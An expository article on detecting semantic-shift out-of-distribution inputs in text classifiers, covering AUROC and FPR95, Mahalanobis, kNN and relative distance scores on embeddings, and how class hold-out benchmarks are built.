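# Semantic-shift out-of-distribution detection in text, and why same-domain inputs overlap in pretrained embedding spaces

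## What semantic shift is and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained model should not try to answer because they differ in kind from its training data. In text it matters most for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes. A banking assistant, for example, might be trained only on requests to move money. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives "I would like to make a transfer" as a request such a system can handle and "What is in my bank accounts?" as one it cannot, since none of its classes concerns balances. A film review pasted into the same chat would fit no class either, but it would also differ from a transfer request in vocabulary, length and tone. The balance question is short and about bank accounts, like the training data, and differs mainly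 in what the customer wants. Detectors often miss it, although they usually catch the film review.

An ordinary classifier cannot reject either message, because it divides a total probability of one among its classes. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains why the classifier can be confident even about an input from outside the training distribution. It computes the probability of a class assuming that the input belongs to that distribution. This equals the probability that the input both has that class and belongs to the distribution, divided by the probability that it belongs to the distribution. For an outside input, both probabilities may be small, say 0.09 and 0.1, but their quotient is 0.9.

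In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the data for the task at hand, here transfer requests. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) state in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that this definition does not depend on the pretraining data, the large body of text a language model is trained on before it is given a particular task. That text may well contain thousands of questions about bank balances, but they are still OOD for this assistant because its developers gave it no class for them.

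### A score, a threshold and two error measures

A detector decides whether to accept an input, separately from the classifier's decision. It computes an OOD score S(x) for each input x, accepts the input as ID if S(x) ≥ γ, where γ is a threshold, and otherwise rejects it as OOD. The score can be a distance to known examples, a classifier's confidence or the probability of the text under a language model. The examples below follow the convention in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023), where high scores mean "familiar". *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) uses the opposite convention.

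By convention, developers set the threshold so that a high fraction of ID texts, usually 95%, passes it. They need only ID data to do this, which matters because nobody has a sample of everything customers will type. The lack of OOD data also limits the choice of score. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that the best possible score is the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, no other score catches more OOD inputs for the same number of false alarms. But the OOD density is unknown in practice, so every real detector relies on some assumption about how OOD inputs will differ from ID ones, and it can fail badly if that assumption is wrong.

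Two numbers commonly summarise performance, and both can be worked out by hand from a small example. Suppose twenty transfer requests and five balance questions receive scores between 0 and 100. Seventeen of the transfer requests score above 80, and the other three score 70, 55 and 30. The balance questions score 75, 60, 50, 40 and 20.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID texts accepted against the share of OOD texts accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID text scores higher than a random OOD text, with ties counted as half. Here there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of ID and OOD texts. The seventeen high-scoring requests each outscore all five OOD texts, which gives 85 pairs. The request at 70 outscores four balance questions, the one at 55 outscores three and the one at 30 outscores one. The ID text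 therefore scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.93. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution texts. For the transfer requests, that means accepting nineteen of the twenty, which puts the threshold at 55. Two of the five balance questions, those at 75 and 60, also pass, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. Lower is better, and a detector that scored texts at random would have an FPR95 of about 95%.

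So a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can still accept two out of five OOD inputs. This happens in real results too. On banking queries, Liu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.896 for one distance score on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but 56.8% of the OOD queries passed at the 95% setting. FPR95 is also less stable than AUROC, because it depends on the few ID texts with the lowest scores. If the transfer request at 55 scored 35 instead, the threshold would fall with it. Four of the five balance questions would then pass, doubling FPR95 to 80%, while AUROC would drop only from 0.93 to 0.91. With small test sets, a difference of several points in FPR95 may be due to a few unusual sentences.

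Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, which makes results comparable across test sets but can mislead anyone planning a deployment. If one message in a hundred is a balance question, then with the original scores, the detector rejects about 50 of the 990 transfer requests in 1,000 messages and catches 6 of the 10 balance questions. Nearly nine in ten of its alarms are then false. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noted this problem in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the paper from which much of this research descends. They added a measure based on precision (the share of alarms that are correct), which does depend on how common OOD inputs are.

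Papers use the name "FAR95" for two different error rates. Chen and colleagues use it for what FPR95 means above. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses it for the share of ID texts rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD texts. In the invented example, that requires catching all five balance questions, which also means rejecting three of the twenty transfer requests, or 15%. The same scores give 40% under Chen and colleagues' definition. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it stays the same when ID and OOD swap roles and the score's direction is reversed.

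OOD detection also differs from selective prediction, in which a model abstains whenever it is likely to be wrong, whether or not the input comes from the training distribution. For example, a model may well abstain on a garbled transfer request even though the request is ID.

### Embeddings, frozen models and fine-tuned models

Many text detectors compute their score from an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. The experiments in *Trust The Typical* (2026), for example, use Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns each text into 1,024 numbers, and apply detection methods that researchers had mostly designed for images. A program can measure the distance between two embeddings, and researchers hope that texts from the known classes lie closer to one another than to anything else.

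Models produce such vectors internally, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must choose which to keep. Uppaal and colleagues use RoBERTa, a pretrained model, and keep the vector of the marker at the start of the text. Liu and colleagues use LLaMA models, which process text from left to right, and keep the vector of the last token.

A frozen model is a pretrained model used without updating its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Uppaal and colleagues call detection with a frozen model "zero-shot", although the detector still needs some task data. The developers run the ID training texts through the model and store their embeddings, or the average embedding of each class, and the detector compares each new input's embedding with the stored ones.

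Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on the labelled ID texts to tell the known classes apart. This changes the model's weights, and therefore the embedding of every text, including texts from classes absent from training. The choice between a fine-tuned and a frozen model depends on the expected shift. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuned embeddings were better for detecting new classes, that frozen ones were better for detecting changes of style or source, and that no existing method did well at both.

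### Semantic and background features

The distinction behind that finding comes from work on bacterial DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, were trying to recognise DNA from unknown classes of bacteria. They trained a model to assign probabilities to sequences from known classes and expected low probabilities for the rest, but the probabilities for the two groups overlapped heavily. The probability depended strongly on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a crude overall statistic that ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. They proposed dividing any input into a background component, which carries statistics of the whole population, and a semantic component, which carries patterns specific to the ID data. For text, they suggested treating very frequent function words as background and the remaining words as semantic.

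Arora and colleagues took this over for text classification and tied it to the label. Write s for the semantic features of a text x, b for its background features and y for its label. They assume:

- p(x) = p(s) · p(b), so the two sets of features are separate and statistically independent.
- p(b | y) = p(b) for every label y. The background looks the same whatever the class.
- p(s | y) ≠ p(s). The semantic features change with the class.

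Semantic shift is a change in the features that determine an input's label, and it typically happens because the input belongs to a class absent from training. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in features that do not depend on the label, such as genre, style or source. For example, if a classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative is given book reviews, the background changes from film to books, but semantic features, such as the words "best" and "beautifully", stay much the same.

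Under these assumptions, if only the semantic features shift, p(b) is the same for ID and OOD inputs and cancels out of the ideal score. The score is then the density of s among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs, so only s helps distinguish the two. But b also varies a lot, and a detector that compares whole texts or whole embeddings picks up that variation as noise.

The decomposition is an idealisation. Ren and colleagues assume independence "for simplicity" and admit that an input is not always easy to split. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that both shifts often occur together, and they classify each test set by whichever seems more prominent. Two further difficulties seem more serious.

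Whether a feature of a text is semantic or background depends on the task. Topic, for example, is the label when sorting news stories into sections but background when judging sentiment. A language model pretrained for no particular task is not given the information needed to distinguish the two. Style can also correlate with the label, even though it looks like background. For example, balance enquiries are mostly phrased as questions and transfer requests mostly as instructions.

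Taken literally, the conditions also misplace the banking example. Suppose the assistant has two classes, domestic transfers and international transfers. Every training message is about moving money, so this feature doesn't help predict the label, and the condition on b makes it background. But a balance question differs from the training messages in exactly this feature. The definition gives the intended answer only if y ranges over the missing classes as well as the known ones. A detector trained on the known classes can't learn that the feature matters, because it has no examples of the missing ones.

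Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid most of this by defining semantic shift through labels alone, as a difference between the training and test classes. Their definition doesn't require dividing the text into parts, and it is safer for deciding whether an input is OOD. The feature-based definition is still useful for thinking about why a score succeeds or fails.

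Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject inputs that show only background shift. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. The model correctly classified 93.8% of new SST-2 sentences and 92.0% of the much longer IMDB reviews, so rejecting the IMDB reviews would mostly have thrown away correct answers. Domain adaptation, which trains a model to perform well on a new domain with the same labels, is a more natural response in that case. Chen and colleagues defend rejection where wrong predictions have serious consequences, since accuracy often falls much further than it did here.

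### One term, several kinds of test

The film review and the balance question are both examples of semantic shift under any of these definitions, because neither belongs to a class in the training data. The film review also involves a background shift, so a detector can reject it on style alone. The table sorts three messages to the transfer assistant by what changes.

| Message | Class | Domain or style | Terms in use |
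|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a balance | new | same | same-domain shift, near-OOD, close-OOD, semantic shift |
| Film review | new | new | cross-domain shift, far-OOD, cross-task shift, often also semantic shift |
| Transfer request in the form of a legal letter | known | new | background shift, non-semantic shift, covariate shift |

In papers, "semantic shift" may refer to either of the top two rows. Zhou and colleagues state that such inputs may come from "unknown categories or irrelevant tasks". Uppaal and colleagues use 20NewsGroups, a collection of online discussion posts sorted by topic, as ID and classify its pairing with SST-2 as semantic shift. They list same-domain shift separately, so readers can tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues reserve "semantic shift" for unseen classes of the same task and call the mixed case "cross-task". Arora and colleagues exclude inputs meant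 for another task because, they argue, users usually know what a system is for.

Definitions of "near" and "far" also vary. Liu and colleagues define near-OOD as the same domain with different classes and far-OOD as a different domain. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, Cho and colleagues (2022) instead call OOD texts "close" if they come from the same dataset as the ID texts and "far" if they come from another. Their far-OOD pairs include CLINC150 (requests to a digital assistant) and Banking77 (bank enquiries), although CLINC150 has its own banking domain. For some pairs, they had to remove classes that appeared in both datasets.

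Hsu and colleagues used images to measure how much a change of domain inflates a detector's measured performance. They split the classes of a large collection in two and trained a classifier on photographs of one half. They then tested three kinds of OOD input, using the classifier's confidence as the score. The AUROC was 75.1 out of 100 for photographs of the unseen classes, 75.5 for sketches of the known classes, and 81.8 for sketches of the unseen classes. With their own, more elaborate score, the AUROC for unseen classes was 69.8 on photographs and 89.1 on sketches. In both comparisons between photographs and sketches of unseen classes, the classes were equally new and only the style of image changed.

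The gap can be even wider in text. Uppaal and colleagues used a frozen RoBERTa and scored each input by its distance to nearby ID embeddings. With 20NewsGroups as ID and SST-2 as OOD, FPR95 was 0. When they split the classes of a single news collection into known and unseen, the same method accepted 84.5% of the unseen-class texts as ID.

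## How distance scores work on embeddings

A distance score adds up the differences between embeddings over hundreds of directions, which largely explains why detectors catch the film review and miss the balance question. The film review differs from the transfer requests in many ways that add up to a large distance, while ordinary variation among the requests can hide the few differences that mark a balance question.

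### From text to decision

Suppose a customer sends "What is in my bank accounts?" to the transfer assistant. RoBERTa-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. It recomputes these vectors at every layer, so the developers must choose both a layer and a token. Uppaal and colleagues use the second-to-last layer.

Instead of keeping one token's vector, the detector can also pool them all by averaging. For a text with S token vectors z₁, …, z_S, the average is

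z̄ = (z₁ + … + z_S) / S.

The OOD score is the negative distance from this vector to the stored ID data, so a high score still means the input is familiar.

Developers should set the threshold on ID texts they have not stored. A stored text is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so it scores far better than any new transfer request would. A threshold based on such scores would reject far more than 5% of real requests. *Trust The Typical* avoids a similar bias by splitting its reference texts in half.

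### Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and cosine distance

The Mahalanobis distance compares a text with the mean of each known class. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) writes it out for text embeddings. Let z be the embedding of the new text x. The detector stores two things:

- μ_c, the mean embedding of the training texts in class c
- Σ, the covariance matrix, which is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training texts, each taken with the mean of its own class

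The score is then

MD_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), S(x) = −min_c MD_c(z).

Strictly, MD_c is a squared distance. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal spread of the ID texts in that direction. If transfer requests have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a difference of 5 adds 0.25 to MD_c along the first and 25 along the second.

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Sharing one covariance matrix keeps the estimation manageable, but in 768 dimensions the matrix still has 295,296 distinct entries. It has no inverse if there are fewer training texts than dimensions, and the inverse is unreliable if there are only slightly more. The finished detector needs little storage because it keeps only the shared matrix and one mean per class, however large the training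 set was.

Real embeddings often violate the Gaussian assumption. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that the classes in an image classifier's embeddings failed a standard test of normality. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace part of the problem to the lengths of the vectors, which vary more than a Gaussian with shared covariance would allow. They found that rescaling every vector to length one improved Mahalanobis scores consistently across 44 image models, but they did not test text.

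Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption altogether. Their kNN distance first rescales each embedding to length one and then measures the ordinary straight-line distance to the k-th nearest stored training embedding:

u = z / ‖z‖, S(x) = −‖u − u₍k₎‖.

Here u₍k₎ is the k-th closest of the stored vectors. This score needs no class labels and no matrix inverse. It assumes that ID texts have close neighbours in the training set and OOD texts do not, and that a vector's length carries no useful information. The detector must also store every training embedding. For 100,000 texts at 768 numbers each, this takes about 300 megabytes in the usual format, compared with about 2.4 megabytes for the covariance matrix. Approximate search methods can find neighbours among billions of vectors within milliseconds. Developers must also choose k. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and settled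 on 50 for an image collection with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred.

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors:

d_cos(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A detector can measure distance to the nearest training texts or to the class means. For vectors of length one, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so a kNN detector on normalised embeddings ranks texts in the same order, and has the same AUROC, whether it uses straight-line or cosine distance to the k-th neighbour. When a paper lists the two distances as separate methods, the methods usually also differ in their reference points or normalisation.

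No version of the distance score is best on every dataset. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object, kNN distance had a lower average FPR95 than Mahalanobis distance (29.2% against 37.9%). But Mahalanobis distance was better at detecting pictures of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), though worse at detecting photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%).

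### How ordinary variation hides a new class

An invented example shows what happens when a new class differs from the known one in a single respect. Suppose the embeddings of one ID class follow a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and the detector has the exact mean and covariance. Rescaling by the covariance gives every direction a variance of one, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID text is the sum of 768 squared random numbers, with each square averaging 1. The sum has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39.

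If we add a new class with the same spread, displaced by 3 standard deviations along one direction, the classes are easy to separate along that direction. A line halfway between them would put only about 7% of each on the wrong side. But the displacement adds just 3² = 9 to the average squared distance, raising it from 768 to 777, while the squared distances of individual texts vary by about 40 either way.

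A random OOD distance minus a random ID distance has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 56. It is positive about 56% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.56. The table also covers larger displacements and FPR95.

| Displacement along one direction | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ID class) | 768 | 39 | – | – |
| 3 standard deviations | 777 | 40 | 0.56 | 92% |
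| 10 standard deviations | 868 | 44 | 0.96 | 22% |
| 30 standard deviations | 1,668 | 72 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last row represents a change of domain, which adds 900 to the squared distance. The detector catches almost every such text. The contribution grows with the square of the displacement, so a shift ten times as large adds a hundred times as much. A domain change can also be spread across many directions. A displacement of about 1.08 standard deviations in each of the 768 directions also adds 900.

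A detector that measured only the one relevant direction would reach an AUROC of 0.98 on the 3-standard-deviation class and accept about 9% of it. The embedding contains nearly all the information needed to separate the two classes, but the Mahalanobis score loses it by giving the other 767 directions equal weight. A detector cannot find the relevant direction from the ID data, because the example constructs the ID class to look the same in every direction. Better estimates of the mean and covariance would not help, since the example already assumes perfect ones. kNN distance would not help either, because it adds up the same 768 directions for every pair of texts.

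The example is simplified, since real embeddings are not perfectly Gaussian and include more than one class. Its AUROC of 0.56 is close to the 0.55 that Uppaal and colleagues measured with Mahalanobis distance on unseen news classes, but the displacement of 3 was arbitrary, so the match is not evidence that real classes differ in this way.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) ran a simulation of the same kind in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They drew two known classes from 1,024-dimensional Gaussians that differed only in the first dimension, and placed the OOD classes further out along that dimension, 8 standard deviations from the nearest known class. The Mahalanobis AUROC was still only 0.831. The calculation used for the table gives 0.834 for this set-up.

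They also looked for the effect in real embeddings. A covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data vary independently of one another in the sense of having no correlation. The Mahalanobis distance is a sum over them:

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_D²/λ_D,

where l_d is the displacement along direction d and λ_d is the ID variance in that direction. Ren and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of 100 kinds of object and tested it on photographs of ten others. The unseen objects had clearly larger terms in the 120 directions with the most ID variance. In all the remaining directions, known and unseen objects had about the same terms, and those directions made up a large part of the total. The AUROC was 0.750.

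### Relative Mahalanobis distance

One remedy is to keep only the directions with the most variance. In the same image experiment, this raised the AUROC to 0.797 with the best choice, 76 directions, but finding that number required OOD examples. Ren and colleagues proposed a correction that has no such setting. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings together, ignoring the class labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and subtract the distance to it:

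RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD₀(z), S(x) = −min_c RMD_c(z).

The idea comes from the likelihood ratios that the 2019 work on bacterial DNA used to cancel background statistics. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, −RMD_c is the log of the ratio of z's density under the Gaussian for class c to its density under the Gaussian for all the classes.

In a direction where the known classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians are nearly identical, so the direction adds nearly the same amount to MD_c and MD₀, and the subtraction removes it. In a direction that separates the known classes, the all-class Gaussian is much wider than any single-class Gaussian, so a text far from every class still gets a high relative distance. In the simulation, the 1,023 uninformative dimensions cancelled and the AUROC rose from 0.831 to 1. In the image experiment, it rose from 0.750 to 0.811.

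The gain on text was larger. Ren and colleagues tested a frozen BERT, an older pretrained model similar to RoBERTa, on the assistant requests in CLINC150, counting requests that matched none of the known intents as OOD. The AUROC was 0.755 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.920 with the relative version. After fine-tuning, the two AUROCs were almost equal.

But the correction depends on where new classes lie. In Ren et al.'s simulation, the OOD classes sat on the same axis that separated the known ones. Moving them by the same 8 standard deviations along any other dimension would have added 64 to both distances. The two increases would have cancelled out, and the AUROC would have been about 0.5, worse than the uncorrected score. With a single known class, as in the 768-dimension example, the two Gaussians coincide and the relative distance is zero for every text.

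For the transfer assistant, relative Mahalanobis distance therefore helps with balance questions only if they also differ from the training messages along directions that separate domestic from international transfers. That seems doubtful because the two classes are so similar. The method is more likely to help an assistant with 150 intents, whose classes differ from one another in many more ways. This may partly explain the large gain on CLINC.

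### Keeping the tokens apart

All the scores so far start from one vector per text, and pooling the token embeddings into that vector may already have removed the difference between ID and OOD texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts and two-dimensional token embeddings. Every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The two groups are easy to tell apart on a plot, but every text's embeddings average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the groups.

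Their method starts from the fact that the Mahalanobis distance can be written as a sum over directions w₁, …, w_D:

d² = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀ z̄ − wⱼᵀ μ)².

Hofmann and colleagues replace the plain average z̄ with a weighted average that differs for each direction wⱼ. Token s gets a weight proportional to exp(β wⱼᵀ z_s), so tokens whose embeddings point along wⱼ count for more, and β controls how much more. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance on averages. The reference value μ also becomes a weighted average, taken over all the tokens in the training texts.

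The method learns the directions from ID texts instead of taking them from the covariance matrix, and the language model stays frozen. Training makes the distances of ID texts small, and an extra term, −log ‖wⱼ‖² for each direction wⱼ, prevents it from doing so trivially by shrinking every wⱼ to zero. An OOD text should then stand out because some of its tokens produce values that ID texts rarely produce.

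The main test used PEGASUS, a summarization model, fine-tuned on BBC news articles. The OOD texts came from four other collections. The table gives FPR95 in percent. Deep SVDD, the best of the earlier methods here, trains a small network to map ID embeddings into a tight sphere.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Articles from 38 news publications | Reddit posts | Casual dialogues | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
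| kNN distance | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 | 60.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Mahalanobis distance already detected nearly all the Reddit posts and dialogues. It failed on news from other publishers, the texts most like the training data, and AP-OOD improved detection most on those texts. The token weighting seems to be responsible, since setting β to 0 raised the mean to 58.6%, while setting it to 0.25 lowered the mean to 4.0%. AP-OOD adds a modest amount of computing time. It took 6.6 milliseconds for 32 texts, compared with 0.5 for Mahalanobis distance and 28.4 for PEGASUS to process the texts.

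Gains were smaller in other text tests. With an English–French translation model, the mean FPR95 on input embeddings fell only from 80.5% to 75.3%. On one set of news sentences from 2014, 95.1% of the OOD inputs passed as ID, no better than random scoring. With Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model, the mean fell from 76.1% to 55.8%. Hofmann and colleagues train the method on ID texts alone, but they use outlier data to choose β and the number of directions, testing candidates on a general collection of web text that stands in for OOD inputs.

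None of the text experiments holds out classes within one domain. The CNN and Daily Mail articles come closest, but they differ from the BBC articles in publisher and house style, and summarisation has no classes to hold out. The only experiment with held-out classes uses sound. A network learned to recognise seven types of machine from recordings, and eight other types served as OOD. AP-OOD accepted 22.4% of the OOD recordings as ID, compared with 36.4% for the classifier's own confidence. Token weighting could plausibly help with the balance question, where most of the difference lies in a few words. But the method still learns its directions from ID texts, so it may not emphasise the words that mark a missing class.

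### Typicality as a safety filter

*Trust The Typical* applies distance-based detection to harmful prompts. Its in-distribution data are ordinary, safe requests to AI assistants, and it treats anything unlike them as a possible threat, so it needs no harmful examples for training. It uses one vector per text but combines three embedding models.

In the technical sense used here, a "typical" text lies in a thin shell around the mean. In the 768-dimension example, the squared distances of ID texts cluster around 768, and practically no ID text lies near the mean, even though the density is highest there. *Trust The Typical* reports such a shell for 10,000 safe prompts in 1,024 dimensions, with distances from the mean that closely follow the Gaussian prediction.

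The filter draws a ball around each safe reference text, just large enough to contain that text's k nearest reference texts. For a new text, it checks whether any of these balls contain the text and counts how many do. It then draws a ball around the new text that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other *test* texts, and computes what share of the reference texts fall inside and whether any do. It computes these four features with each of three embedding models, which gives twelve numbers per text. A simple density model or a one-class classifier, fitted to the same features of safe texts, turns the twelve numbers into a score.

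On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the version with the one-class classifier reached AUROCs of 0.963 to 0.994. On embeddings from one of the three models, kNN distance reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 and Mahalanobis distance 0.62 to 0.73. The filter flagged 2.0% to 18.6% of safe prompts when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, which is how the paper defines "FPR@95".

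Much of the improvement depends on comparing test texts with one another. On four collections, the filter flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts when it used only the two features based on the reference balls, and less than 2% when it used all four features. A benchmark supplies thousands of test texts at once, and the filter may detect harmful ones partly because they lie close together. An assistant that receives one odd message in a hundred would have far fewer odd texts to compare.

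These six tests also change the domain, because the safe texts are instructions to an assistant, while many of the toxic ones are social-media posts or comments. The same version's AUROC varied more, from 0.58 to 0.96, on six collections of adversarial or harmful prompts, where the OOD texts look more like the safe ones.

Two further tests come closer to same-domain shift, although neither holds out topic classes. The first uses pairs of assistant responses, treating the one human raters preferred as ID and the rejected one as OOD. The two often differ by a phrase or a single word, and their embeddings have cosine similarities above 0.95. Every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. The paper attributes this to profanity in the preferred responses, which makes profanity typical of the ID data, but the small differences between the paired texts could also explain it. The second test uses toxic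 prompts and OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two versions of the filter, trained on 3,500 of the safe prompts, reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93, but they flagged 22% and 25% of safe prompts when they caught 95% of the toxic ones.

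## Test sets that change the classes and keep the domain

A detector that rejects every film review may still accept every balance question, so testing same-domain detection requires OOD inputs like the balance question. Most early studies instead used one dataset as ID and another as OOD, which is convenient because both datasets already exist and nobody has to decide which classes to leave out.

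A pair of this kind mostly tests whether a detector can tell where a text comes from. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word counts of both ID and OOD texts, an advantage no real detector has, and tested it on other texts from the same two sources. Its AUROC was at least 0.998 on all six ID/OOD pairings of three review collections (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp). All three collections have the same two classes, positive and negative, so the classifier must have relied on subject, style or length. When the OOD texts came from unseen classes of a single news collection, its AUROC was only 0.720.

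Arora and colleagues call this classifier an "oracle" and use it to estimate the best achievable result. On the news test, however, the confidence of a fine-tuned RoBERTa that had seen no OOD text scored higher, at 0.789. Word counts can tell two datasets apart, but they miss much of what separates one news class from another.

### Holding out classes

A class hold-out split divides the classes of one dataset into known (ID) and unseen (OOD) ones. Arora and colleagues built one from News Category, a collection of HuffPost news, with the five most frequent classes as ID and the other 36 as OOD. They built another from DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia texts in 14 subject classes, with the first four as ID and the other ten as OOD. Both splits keep the source fixed, but the word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 on the second, so the unseen DBPedia classes are almost as easy to recognise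 from their vocabulary as a different dataset would be.

Unlike DBPedia, News Category has overlapping classes, such as "Arts", "Arts & Culture" and "Culture & Arts". Splitting the classes by frequency can make one near-duplicate in-distribution and another OOD, so the detector has to reject articles that would fit a known class. Uppaal and colleagues avoided this by keeping similar classes together. They put all three arts classes on the OOD side, along with both "Parenting" and "Parents". They also resampled the articles because some classes were far larger than others.

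Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, merged similar classes instead. This reduced a later version of the collection from 42 classes to 17. They used the seven largest as ID and the other ten as OOD. Both approaches make a detector's mistakes easier to interpret, but they also remove some of the hardest cases, in which a new class closely resembles a known one. A deployed system may well receive inputs from such classes.

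Datasets for digital assistants sort requests by intent, the action the user wants. CLINC150 has ten domains with 15 intents each. Liu and colleagues use only its Banking or its Travel domain, with half the intents as ID and the rest as OOD. Every request in a test set is therefore about the same subject, which varies less than in a news split.

The seven intents in the SNIPS dataset are much less closely related. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) holds out the intents for checking the weather and booking a restaurant, leaving five that include rating a book. A weather question and a book rating are both short requests to an assistant, but they have little else in common.

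### Writing queries that fit no class

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, object that held-out classes are too coherent. People who only partly know what an assistant can do make varied requests that do not fall into a few neat groups. For CLINC150, Larson and colleagues therefore collected 1,200 out-of-scope queries, which match none of the dataset's 150 intents, alongside 22,500 that match one.

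Crowd workers wrote some of the out-of-scope queries by mistake, while trying to write a request for a known intent. They wrote others in response to prompts about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four queries per prompt. One out-of-scope query is "how are my sports teams doing". The known and out-of-scope queries are similar in style because crowd workers wrote both in the same way.

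Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, similarly collected OOD sentences for an existing dataset of 43,000 requests with about a dozen intents. They showed annotators at least five examples of each intent and asked for sentences that fitted none of the intents. Two other annotators then checked each sentence. The result, ROSTD, has about 4,590 OOD sentences.

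Many of these sentences differ from the known requests in form as well as intent. Gangal and colleagues classify 28% of them as subjective questions, such as "What color goes well with navy blue?", and some are not requests at all, such as "all Star Wars movie are great". A detector could reject such sentences and still miss a new intent phrased like the known requests.

### In-domain and out-of-domain queries compared

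Purpose-written queries can also come from other domains. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, read 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and found that four related to banking and none to credit cards. For an assistant that handles only banking or only credit cards, nearly all of these queries are therefore cross-domain inputs.

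They built in-domain tests to compare with these. They held out five of the 15 intents in each of the Banking and Credit cards domains, choosing ones that resembled the intents they kept. In Banking, for example, questions about when a bill is due were out of scope, but questions about the amount of the bill stayed in scope. They also held out 27 randomly chosen intents from the 77 in BANKING77, a dataset of bank enquiries. They then fine-tuned five pretrained models on a few examples per known intent and rejected any query if the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold.

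The table gives results, in percent, for RoBERTa with five training examples per intent. In-scope accuracy is the share of known-intent queries that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that it rejects, and precision is the share of rejected queries that are actually out of scope.

| Known intents | Out-of-scope queries | In-scope accuracy | Recall | Precision |
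|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (10) | in-domain | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Banking (10) | out-of-domain | 83.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 |
| Credit cards (10) | in-domain | 64.5 | 86.8 | 63.3 |
| Credit cards (10) | out-of-domain | 81.2 | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| BANKING77 (50) | in-domain | 43.0 | 83.1 | 46.3 |
| BANKING77 (50) | out-of-domain | 62.1 | 93.9 | 68.7 |

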